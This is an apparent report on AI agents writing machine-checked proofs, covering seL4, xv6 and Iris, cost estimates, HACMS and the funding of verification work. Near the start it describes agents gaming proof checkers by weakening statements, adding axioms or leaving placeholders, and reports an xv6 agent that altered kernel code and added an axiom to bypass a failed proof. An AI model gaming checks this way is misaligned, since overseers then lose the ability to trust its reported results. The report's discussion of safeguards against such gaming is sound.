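Suppose a model has to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The proof has to establish Q first and then P. If the model tries to establish Q from the fact that P is true, the checker stops at that line and reports that Q is still unproved. The model then uses the fact that Q is true, and the checker accepts the proof.

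Nobody needs to trust the model to write correct proofs, because a proof counts only once the checker accepts it. A wrong attempt only wastes computing time. But the checker does not establish that the model has proved the right statement. An AI agent could weaken the statement, add an axiom that assumes the result, or leave a placeholder like Isabelle's "sorry". *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a set of automatic checks that block all of these and stop any proof step that runs for more than five minutes.

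Such precautions are necessary. During the 102-day kernel project, an agent could not prove a function correct because the function had a bug the agent had not spotted. The agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around the problem.

Conventional provers can also do much of the work. The one used for line 14 proved 92% of the lemmas, but engineers had tuned it to one company's models, whereas a general-purpose AI agent can read an unfamiliar project and choose its own approach.

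### Tests on existing proofs

A common test is to delete the proofs from a finished project and see how many an AI system can restore. He, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with seL4 in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. They trained a small language model on 26,081 of its theorems and tested it on about 2,800 others. At each point in a proof, the model generated up to 128 possible next steps, and other programs discarded those that led to a false statement. If the search failed, a conventional prover tried to finish the proof.

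The system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for the conventional prover alone. However, the original proofs of the theorems it solved made up only 36.2% of the lines of proof in the test, because the system did best on short proofs. It proved only about 20% of the theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines. Effort on seL4 rose in proportion to lines of proof, so 36% is probably the better estimate of the labour saved.

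He and colleagues also report an average saving of 71.1% of the effort when people write the beginning of a proof and the model completes it. This average gives a one-line proof as much weight as a hundred-line one. The figure also applies only if people already know the right first steps, which are often the hardest part.

Claude Code, a newer, general-purpose agent, did much better on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that share memory. Iris uses the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Kan and colleagues gave the agent all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules, with the proofs removed. It proved every one in about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes each. It proved 79% on the first attempt, and the hardest took 28 of the 30 permitted retries. The agent also proved all 318 lemmas in another library, where earlier AI provers had proved about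 one in eight.

The original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. But memorization probably does not explain the result, because the agent's proofs differed from the originals in all but trivial cases, and the agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in the Lean version of Iris.

A more serious limitation is that experts had already found and stated all the lemmas, which were true and together sufficient to build the library. On a new project, someone has to discover them. How people divide up the material also affects the success rate. The Lean version uses 72 lemmas to cover the same material that the Coq version covers in 49, and the agent proved 90.3% of the smaller Lean lemmas on its first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the larger Coq lemmas.

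The seL4 repository now has about 66,913 theorems and lemmas, according to *PROMISE* (2026). At the average speed of the Iris test, proving them all again would take about 6,000 hours of model time, or a month for eight agents working in parallel. Nobody seems to have tried this, and seL4's lemmas may take longer to prove than those in the Iris test.

### A kernel in 102 days

The best evidence on a whole system is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. The kernel has a file system and runs on several processor cores at once, which no full proof of seL4 covers.

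Their main theorem describes what the computer may display. If the user types "echo hello world", the only permitted output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. To prove this, the researchers had to show that the kernel handles memory, interrupts and the disk correctly, in whatever order events happen on the cores, and even if the power fails. The proof applies to the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it.

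| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 165,000 lines | 1.27 million lines, including specifications |
| Elapsed time | just over four years | 102 days |
| Human effort on specifications, tools and proof | 20.5 person-years | about 0.6 person-years |
| Processor cores | one | eight |

The 0.6 person-years is the total if both researchers worked on the project full-time. They typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter. In a typical prompt, they told an agent to finish the proof of a particular function.

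The project spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also rented several computers. Paying by use could have cost much more. The agents processed 174 billion tokens (short pieces of text) as input, nearly all stored from earlier requests. At an assumed 50 cents per million, the stored tokens alone would cost $86,000. With labour at £200,000 per person-year, the project would still cost less than £200,000, compared with about £4m for the same kind of work on seL4.

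This comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it is. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from Iris and an existing mathematical description of the processor, while the seL4 team had to work out much of its method from scratch. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had also verified file systems before, and a less experienced team would have needed more time. Their proof doesn't show that secrets cannot leak from one program to another, or that a program will ever make progress. On the other hand, xv6 wasn't designed to be easy to verify, and its proof covers start-up code and hardware details that seL4's proof assumes are correct.

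Other projects suggest that agents can write large proofs. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes a memory manager for the OCaml language and an implementation of TLS 1.3, which secures web connections. Each has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. *APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) reports using AI to write and verify all 121 algorithm variants in a textbook, 81 of which run in parallel.

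*Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) reports that AI models wrote 78,277 lines on topology in 19 active days using Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4. That is about 4,100 lines a day, compared with nearly 70 for a member of the seL4 team. The gap in useful work is probably smaller, because AI-written proofs tend to be wordier.

AI can also find difficult proofs in mathematics. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* reports that the start-up's model, Aristotle, produced formally verified solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest's organisers had already written those problems, but verifying new software also requires writing a specification.

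### An seL4-sized project with AI

The table uses the seL4 team's task list to estimate how many person-years of human work a similar project would take today. It assumes people still design and program the kernel and write its specifications, while AI takes over a share of the 11 person-years of proof work. It also adds 0.9 person-years for review, enough for two people to each read the 4,900-line abstract specification at 50 lines a day.

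| Task | No AI | AI writes 50% | AI writes 90% | AI writes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel design and code | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Specifications | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra review | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Proofs | 11 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total with existing tools** | **13.7** | **9.1** | **4.7** | **3.7** |
| New frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total with new tools** | **22.7** | **18.1** | **13.7** | **12.7** |

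With existing tools, labour costs fall from £2.7m to about £0.7m, at £200,000 per person-year. Raising AI's share of the proof work from 90% to 99% saves only one more person-year, because most of the remaining human effort goes into design, specification and review. At 99%, these make up 97% of it.

New tools would be the largest cost if people had to build them without AI. They probably won't have to, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich built their framework with agents during the same 102 days. Agents also wrote many of the intermediate specifications for xv6, so the other human tasks may take less work as well.

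But the table may underestimate how much of the proof needs people. About 6.4 of the 11 person-years went into seL4's invariants, which people had to think of before they could prove them. If a quarter of the work on invariants still needs a person, the total at 99% rises from 3.7 to 5.3 person-years.

Computing could also become a major cost. ARIA's planned cybersecurity teams may each spend up to £1.4m on it over seven cycles, about twice the staff cost in the 99% column. The xv6 project needed far less computing, so a team spending £1.4m would be paying for many more attempts or for larger systems.

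### Are the old person-year figures obsolete?

The 11 person-years spent on the seL4 proof are no longer a good estimate of the labour an expert team would need for a similar proof. AI may also change how effort grows with the size of the system. On seL4, the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement. If AI writes the proofs, longer proofs mainly require more computing, while the human work of specification may grow more nearly in proportion to the code. A system of 100,000 lines would then need much less labour than the 816 person-years implied by quadratic growth.

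Proofs have also become faster to repair. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs 26 times for new versions of xv6. Half of the updates they could measure took 35 minutes of agent time or less, whereas reverifying seL4 after adding one feature took about a person-year. Most of the xv6 updates were easier than the seL4 change because they only dealt with code that had moved to a different address. The longest, which also involved a change to the specification, took 12.2 hours.

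The old figures are still partly relevant because agents needed human guidance. They were poor at choosing abstractions. When they first tried to verify xv6's file system, they described everything in terms of disk block contents, which made the specifications too long to work with. The researchers had to make them use files and directories instead. On other tasks, agents spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Three parts of the project took three attempts before the researchers understood the problem well enough to give useful instructions.

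Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described the human role as that of a "project manager" when Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed guidance. Projects still need someone in that role. AI has reduced the number of experts a project needs, but a team with no expert could easily pay for a lot of useless proof.

A theorem can also be much weaker than it looks. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers found that their theorem about surviving crashes was worthless. It assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover files on a disk after a power failure. An agent had recorded this assumption in a design document that the researchers had not read in full. By the end, the project had 165,505 lines of such notes.

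F*'s guide warns that agents can produce far more than people can review. The xv6 project avoided most of that burden because the final theorem does not depend on trusting the intermediate specifications. If two of them conflict, the final proof fails. To understand the main theorem, a reviewer has to read 4,627 lines of definitions instead of 1.27 million lines of proof. The theorem also depends on a separate 21,212-line model of the processor.

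Maintaining the proofs could still be difficult without AI. The agents wrote long, specialised proofs that a computer can check quickly but people would find tedious to edit. They were also better at writing new proofs than at revising existing ones. A public body that takes over such a proof should therefore budget for AI as well as for people.

### Turning intentions into specifications

AI can write code faster than it can verify it. In February 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* reported that Anthropic's agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000. Nobody had proved it correct. Cheaper proofs would help only if someone also wrote down what such programs should do.

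*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with only the numbers that appeared once. Only the user can settle which is right. If an AI system guesses wrong and writes both the program and its specification, it can produce a valid proof that the program meets a specification the user didn't want.

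A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs on which several possible programs give different answers, then asks the user which answer is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with the tool, compared with 40% without it. The result is promising, but the tasks were short programming exercises. For a power company's firewall, several departments might have to agree on each answer.

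Another method tests the specification itself. Suppose a program should list the numbers that two lists share, and the specification requires every number in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3, which satisfies the specification. A tester then changes the answer to an empty list, which is wrong but also satisfies the specification. The specification is therefore incomplete and should also require every shared number to appear in the result.

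Expert reviewers had labelled a specification with this fault as "strong". The method can catch mistakes that people miss, but only if the tester thinks of wrong answers that expose them. Conditions that AI models wrote to check the results of Java programs caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection. Such conditions are useful for testing but fall far short of a complete specification.

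AI proof attempts can also improve specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked an agent to prove a rough specification, expecting the proof to fail, because the attempt showed them which cases they had overlooked. Correcting the specification was still slow. Each revision for the "hello world" theorem took about an hour, and they found the problems one at a time.

Public programmes are planning for people to keep this role. One team in DARPA's PROVERS programme is developing AI agents to build systems on seL4. A talk listed by seL4 (2026) for its annual summit describes set points where people work on the design with the agents, write and validate the properties, and audit the results.

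### Can public programmes rely on private money?

Two start-ups that specialise in AI-written proofs have raised at least $495m. Axiom raised $200m in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6bn, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Harmonic announced a latest round of $120m, and SiliconANGLE (2025) lists two earlier Harmonic rounds of $100m and $75m.

At $1.30 to the pound, this is about £380m, more than six times ARIA's headline budget for Safeguarded AI. It is also more than four times the $117m identified for DARPA's programmes. Investors have provided this money, and the companies may spend it over several years.

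Only some of the money will go towards verifying software. Axiom wants to prove that AI-generated code is safe (SiliconANGLE, *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe*, 2026). Harmonic focuses more on mathematics. Code Metal raised $125m to rewrite defence software with AI, but it is unclear how much of that will pay for proofs.

Companies that make general-purpose models probably matter more. Claude, which Anthropic did not build specifically for proving theorems, wrote the proofs for both xv6 and Iris. There seems to be no public figure for what such companies spend on making their models better at writing proofs.

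ARIA was counting on this private investment when it cancelled its £18m machine-learning award. The results so far support that decision, at least for proof writing.

Relying on a private model is less risky for proofs than for most other work. If the company raises its prices or withdraws the model, anyone can still check the existing proofs with free software. It would be harder to replace the model for writing new proofs and repairing old ones. When Kan and colleagues gave 40 short lemmas to Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download, it proved all of them but took about seven times as long as Claude. Kimi often failed on lemmas that needed proofs of more than about 50 lines, while Claude wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines.

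## Are three or four years long enough?

Three or four years can be long enough to build a secure system on a proof that somebody else has finished. The best example is HACMS, a DARPA programme that protected a helicopter from hackers in under five years. It used seL4, whose developers had started work almost eight years before HACMS began. No short programme seems to have solved a verification problem for which nobody had a method. Short programmes also tend to end without settling who will maintain the results, and seL4 nearly lost its team over this in 2021.

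### Where the time went

The first seL4 proof took almost five years, including the pilot project. SACEM took more than six years from the start of serious work to carrying its first passengers, and line 14 opened nine years after work on its tools began. Besides doing the proofs, the engineers had to build tools, find people who could use them, settle the requirements and convince a customer or regulator.

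AI has shortened the work on tools the most. Work on the B-method's tools began three years before the contract for line 14, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents built the framework for xv6 within the project's 102 days.

Hiring is harder to speed up. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, and many of the techniques still took a doctorate to use. A rich funder can hire these people away from other projects but cannot train new ones in a few months, and AI only partly eases the shortage.

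The slowest part of setting requirements is often getting people to decide. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe having to decide whether a military drone's software should refuse an order that would crash the aircraft. They decided that an authorised operator may order anything, so the drone only has to check that an order is properly formed and comes from someone with authority. Those checks are much easier to specify than what makes an order safe. AI could have suggested this option, but somebody responsible for the aircraft would still have had to choose it.

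Acceptance is the hardest part to shorten. RATP spent about 18 months checking SACEM before it carried passengers. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, took about three person-years to build. Its author described it in print in 2006, but Fisher and colleagues reported in 2017 that work to allow its use in aviation was still under way. More money can pay for more assessors, and AI can prepare their documents, but neither can shorten flight tests or the months of trouble-free operation.

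Faster proof therefore speeds up a project as a whole by a smaller factor. Suppose a project spends one year on requirements, two on proof and one on acceptance. If AI makes the proof ten times as fast, the project takes 2.2 years instead of four.

### HACMS, 2012 to 2017

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from August 2012 to April 2017, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, was one of its three programme managers.

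HACMS was a bigger programme than ARIA's Safeguarded AI. DARPA's budget documents give $8.3m for 2012, $16.1m for 2013, $23.9m for 2014 and $24m for 2015, with a request for $34.5m for 2016. Without the final year, these sums come to about $107m, or £82m at $1.30 to the pound. That is about 40% more than Safeguarded AI's headline budget, before allowing for inflation, and HACMS lasted more than a year longer. The team that worked on aircraft received $18m.

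This team developed its methods on a hobby quadcopter that every researcher could inspect. Boeing then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Another team worked on ground vehicles, including an army truck.

Before anyone changed the software, a "Red Team" of professional hackers had six weeks to attack the vehicles, with full access to the source code. DARPA reports that they found significant vulnerabilities in all four vehicles it tested. They could take over the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and crash the operator's computer. They broke into the helicopter within an hour.

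The aircraft team then combined several methods:

- Galois, a software company, created a programming language called Ivory. A common attack is to send a message longer than the space reserved for it, so that the excess overwrites other data. Ivory prevents programs from making this kind of memory error.
- For each component, the engineers wrote a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees. A program then checked that the contracts together implied the required property of the whole aircraft. One such property was that the helicopter never obeys a ground station without the right level of authority.
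- seL4 ran on the mission computer, which handles communication and the camera. It kept the critical programs there apart from the rest. A separate flight computer kept the aircraft stable.

The Red Team came back at the end of each 18-month phase.

| Stage | Software | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Remote | Attackers took over both aircraft |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Mostly rewritten, no seL4 | Remote, for six weeks | Failed |
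| Phase 2, both aircraft | seL4 on the mission computer | From inside, with full control of the camera's Linux system | Camera software destroyed in a test on the quadcopter, flight unaffected |
| Phase 3, helicopter | More of the flight software rewritten | Infected USB device, malicious camera software | Failed |

DARPA's case study *HACMS* reports that the Red Team also attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard. The attackers could not get out of the camera's partition, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft flew. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to try to break into the quadcopter. None succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

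These are very good results, but they don't prove that the aircraft are secure. Judging by the attacks it tried, the Red Team found the vehicles resilient "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". The programme assumed that the hardware was correct, and the engineers could not stop anyone from jamming the radio. The helicopter's flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the flight computer had no direct contact with the outside world. They also left most of the tool that assembled the final software unverified.

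### How much did HACMS owe to the seL4 proof?

Fisher and colleagues say that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was "crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the HACMS program". The second phase depended most directly on seL4. Once the Red Team controlled the camera's Linux system, seL4 kept the team away from the critical software on the same computer. Its developers had finished the correctness proof three years before HACMS began and the confidentiality proof three months after it began. The secure helicopter took more than twelve years, counting from the start of the seL4 project.

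But the quadcopter withstood its first six weeks of attacks without seL4. The team had rewritten about 80,000 lines of code in 16 months and proved that the aircraft was free of memory errors and would ignore messages from anyone without the right credentials. These properties are weaker than seL4's full correctness, and the first version lacked some of the original navigation functions. Still, a short programme can evidently gain a lot from a safer language and a careful design.

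HACMS also saved time by leaving some of the old software in place. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher compares the method to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes. In the first phase, Boeing put seL4 underneath the helicopter's existing Linux system, and in later phases its engineers replaced the critical parts. The helicopter's first flight tests took place 18 months earlier than planned. It probably helped that the manufacturer was on the team, because nobody had to persuade it to try the results afterwards.

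ARIA's cybersecurity teams can start from seL4 too, and they have AI agents that did not exist in 2012. They will need both, because even a team that started on schedule has only 15 months in total, and the HACMS team took 16 months to deliver its first quadcopter for testing. A team trying to prove that a neural network keeps a power grid stable would have no finished proof of that kind to build on.

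### Keeping the proofs in step with the code

A proof applies to one version of a program. When a developer proposes a change to seL4, a computer reruns the tests and all the proofs. If a proof fails, either the change has introduced a bug or the proof needs updating. At least one trusted expert must also approve the change. Heiser describes this process in microkerneldude's *Where is seL4 Heading?* (2021) and notes that the proofs can catch a bug that every reviewer has missed. The developers still occasionally found bugs in the unverified versions of the kernel, which lack this protection.

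Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that the team had been updating the proofs continually since 2009. Most changes came from new features, simpler interfaces or better performance. The verified code did not need the constant bug fixes that ordinary software does. Klein called the updates "significant work" but said the team could keep up. Predicting how much work an update would take was "a bit of a black art", because a change to something central can invalidate much of the proof. Anyone who wanted a verified feature that was not already planned had to fund it.

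Nobody seems to have published the yearly cost of this work, but the amount of proof to maintain has grown. The first proof had 165,000 handwritten lines, and Trustworthy Systems now counts nearly a million lines of proof steps, including those for later properties and more types of processor.

### CSIRO withdraws

In May 2021, CSIRO, the Australian national research agency that had taken over NICTA, decided to disband the seL4 team. A spokesperson called the field "a mature area of technology" that was now well supported elsewhere, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. The decision was part of a restructuring around AI that affected up to 70 jobs. The team had already shrunk from 38 people in January 2020 to 26 a year later (Heiser 2022, *The seL4 Foundation*).

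CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, defended the decision before the Australian Senate. He found it "difficult to see an opportunity to build an industry in Australia" because seL4 was mature and open source. He said AI was the agency's priority and promised a greater national benefit. Heiser quotes this evidence in *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (microkerneldude, 2021) and replies that seL4 had already led to new companies and defence work in Australia. He adds that several makers of self-driving cars had chosen seL4 to protect their AI systems from hackers.

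Marshall had a point about who benefits. Anyone in the world can use open-source software, so one country's taxpayers may end up paying for everyone. The claim that seL4 was mature is weaker, because it was ready for use but much of the research was unfinished. Heiser's *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (microkerneldude, 2021) lists the problems still open, including proofs for multicore processors and protection against leaks through timing. The US Air Force was helping to pay for the work on timing, and CSIRO returned the Air Force's money.

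The University of New South Wales agreed within a day to support the team for about six months. Many members received job offers within days of the news, and Heiser thought losing them was a bigger danger than losing CSIRO's money. By January 2022, the team had 22 people, nine of them new. Ten former members had moved to other jobs in the seL4 community, and another ten had left the community.

### Who has paid since?

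Companies that use seL4 have taken over part of the cost by paying through the seL4 Foundation, which the team set up in April 2020. The foundation's budget grew tenfold after CSIRO withdrew, though Heiser does not give the amount. Its members included the car makers NIO and Li Auto. The leaders of the original verification also founded Proofcraft, a company that sells proof work.

Governments still pay for some of the work on seL4. The project says an Australian Research Council grant made possible its confidentiality proof for RISC-V, an open processor design. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses seL4 to keep government systems separate and joined the seL4 Foundation in 2022. In its announcement, the NCSC said the kernel had saved money by reducing the need for special hardware. The NCSC later paid for the project's new documentation site, according to the Foundation.

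Maintenance has continued under this arrangement. Contributors to seL4 15.0.0 (2026) include people from Proofcraft, the university and two other companies. Andronick reported in *seL4 Foundation Update* (2025) that the kernel now has a verified version for every ARM processor it supports. Proofcraft has also completed the security proofs for 64-bit ARM, according to the seL4 Foundation.

The larger proofs still depend on separate funding for each one. In 2021, Heiser named two "big ticket" projects that needed outside money, 64-bit ARM and multicore. Proofcraft has finished the 64-bit ARM proof. No full multicore proof appears to exist, although Heiser said that year that the team knew how to do it and lacked only the funding.

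In November 2025, the seL4 Foundation was leaving the Linux Foundation, which had hosted it, to become a separate organisation. The plan was to complete the move within a year (Andronick, 2025, *heads-up regarding seL4 Foundation memberships cancellations*).

The B-method has had a steadier income than seL4. Railway operators keep ordering new lines and extending old ones, so suppliers have a commercial reason to maintain their models and tools. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the company has developed and distributed Atelier B since 1993. RATP extended line 14 in 2024, more than 25 years after the first trains ran. CLEARSY sells the tool and has an interest in praising it, but these dates don't depend on its opinion of the tool. seL4 had no customer like RATP when CSIRO withdrew, and the companies that depended on it had to organise their support in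 a hurry.

### Short programmes or long commitments?

The main argument for flexibility, from ARIA's Ammann, is that nobody can say which systems will still be hard to verify in two years, because AI is improving quickly but at an uncertain rate. Ammann therefore wants ARIA to keep revising what counts as an ambitious target. The machine-learning award that ARIA cancelled supports the case for flexibility, since a ten-year commitment would have locked the money in.

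Heiser argues for longer support because problems such as timing leaks take many years to solve, and the people who can solve them do not stay available between grants. Hoare and Misra had similar reasons for wanting 15 years for their million lines of verified software. The multicore proof of seL4 has outlasted funding cycles and is still unfinished after more than a decade.

AI has weakened Heiser's argument as it applies to ordinary software. A team that loses some of its experts can now recover more easily than it could in 2021, because agents can write and repair many of the proofs. But the xv6 project still depended on two experienced researchers, and somebody has to keep employing people like them between programmes.

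CSIRO's decision also shows how redirecting money towards AI can go wrong. In 2021, the agency treated verification and AI as competing priorities. Five years later, ARIA and DARPA are funding work that combines them. CSIRO had employed some of the few people with the right experience for this work. It could hardly have predicted how good AI would become at writing proofs, but keeping a small team would have left it able to do such work.

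It makes sense to review targets every few months, as ARIA plans to do in cybersecurity, and to drop those that AI companies will reach anyway. But this is a poor way to fund the people who maintain shared tools, because even a six-month gap in funding can lead them to take other jobs. It also doesn't suit research on large neural controllers, where three years may pass before anyone knows whether a method works.

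### What happens when the current programmes end?

Ammann expects the most important applications to come after ARIA's programme ends, when other researchers and companies build on the results, so the tools will be open source or under similarly permissive licences by default. But Ammann lists the tools' maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the questions ARIA is "still trying to figure out". For the applications, Ammann suggests that companies could sell the verified products or that partners in each industry could adopt them.

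seL4's experience suggests that an open licence is necessary but won't be enough. It allowed the project to survive CSIRO's withdrawal, but by then companies were already building products on the kernel and had a reason to pay. ARIA's tools may not have such users by the end of 2027. Five people to maintain them would cost about £1m a year at £200,000 each, so ten years of upkeep would take about a sixth of the headline budget.

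DARPA's plan for HACMS was to create demand for the programme's methods. Fisher and colleagues hoped military buyers would start to require proofs, which would make suppliers learn the methods and then use them in civilian products such as pacemakers. In the programme's last phase, the researchers studied how to apply their tools to satellites, ground robots and other military systems. Congress later directed the Pentagon to study the methods, a much weaker step than requiring them in contracts, as RATP did. DARPA does not seem to have published any plan for maintaining the results of its newer AI programmes, AIQ and CLARA.
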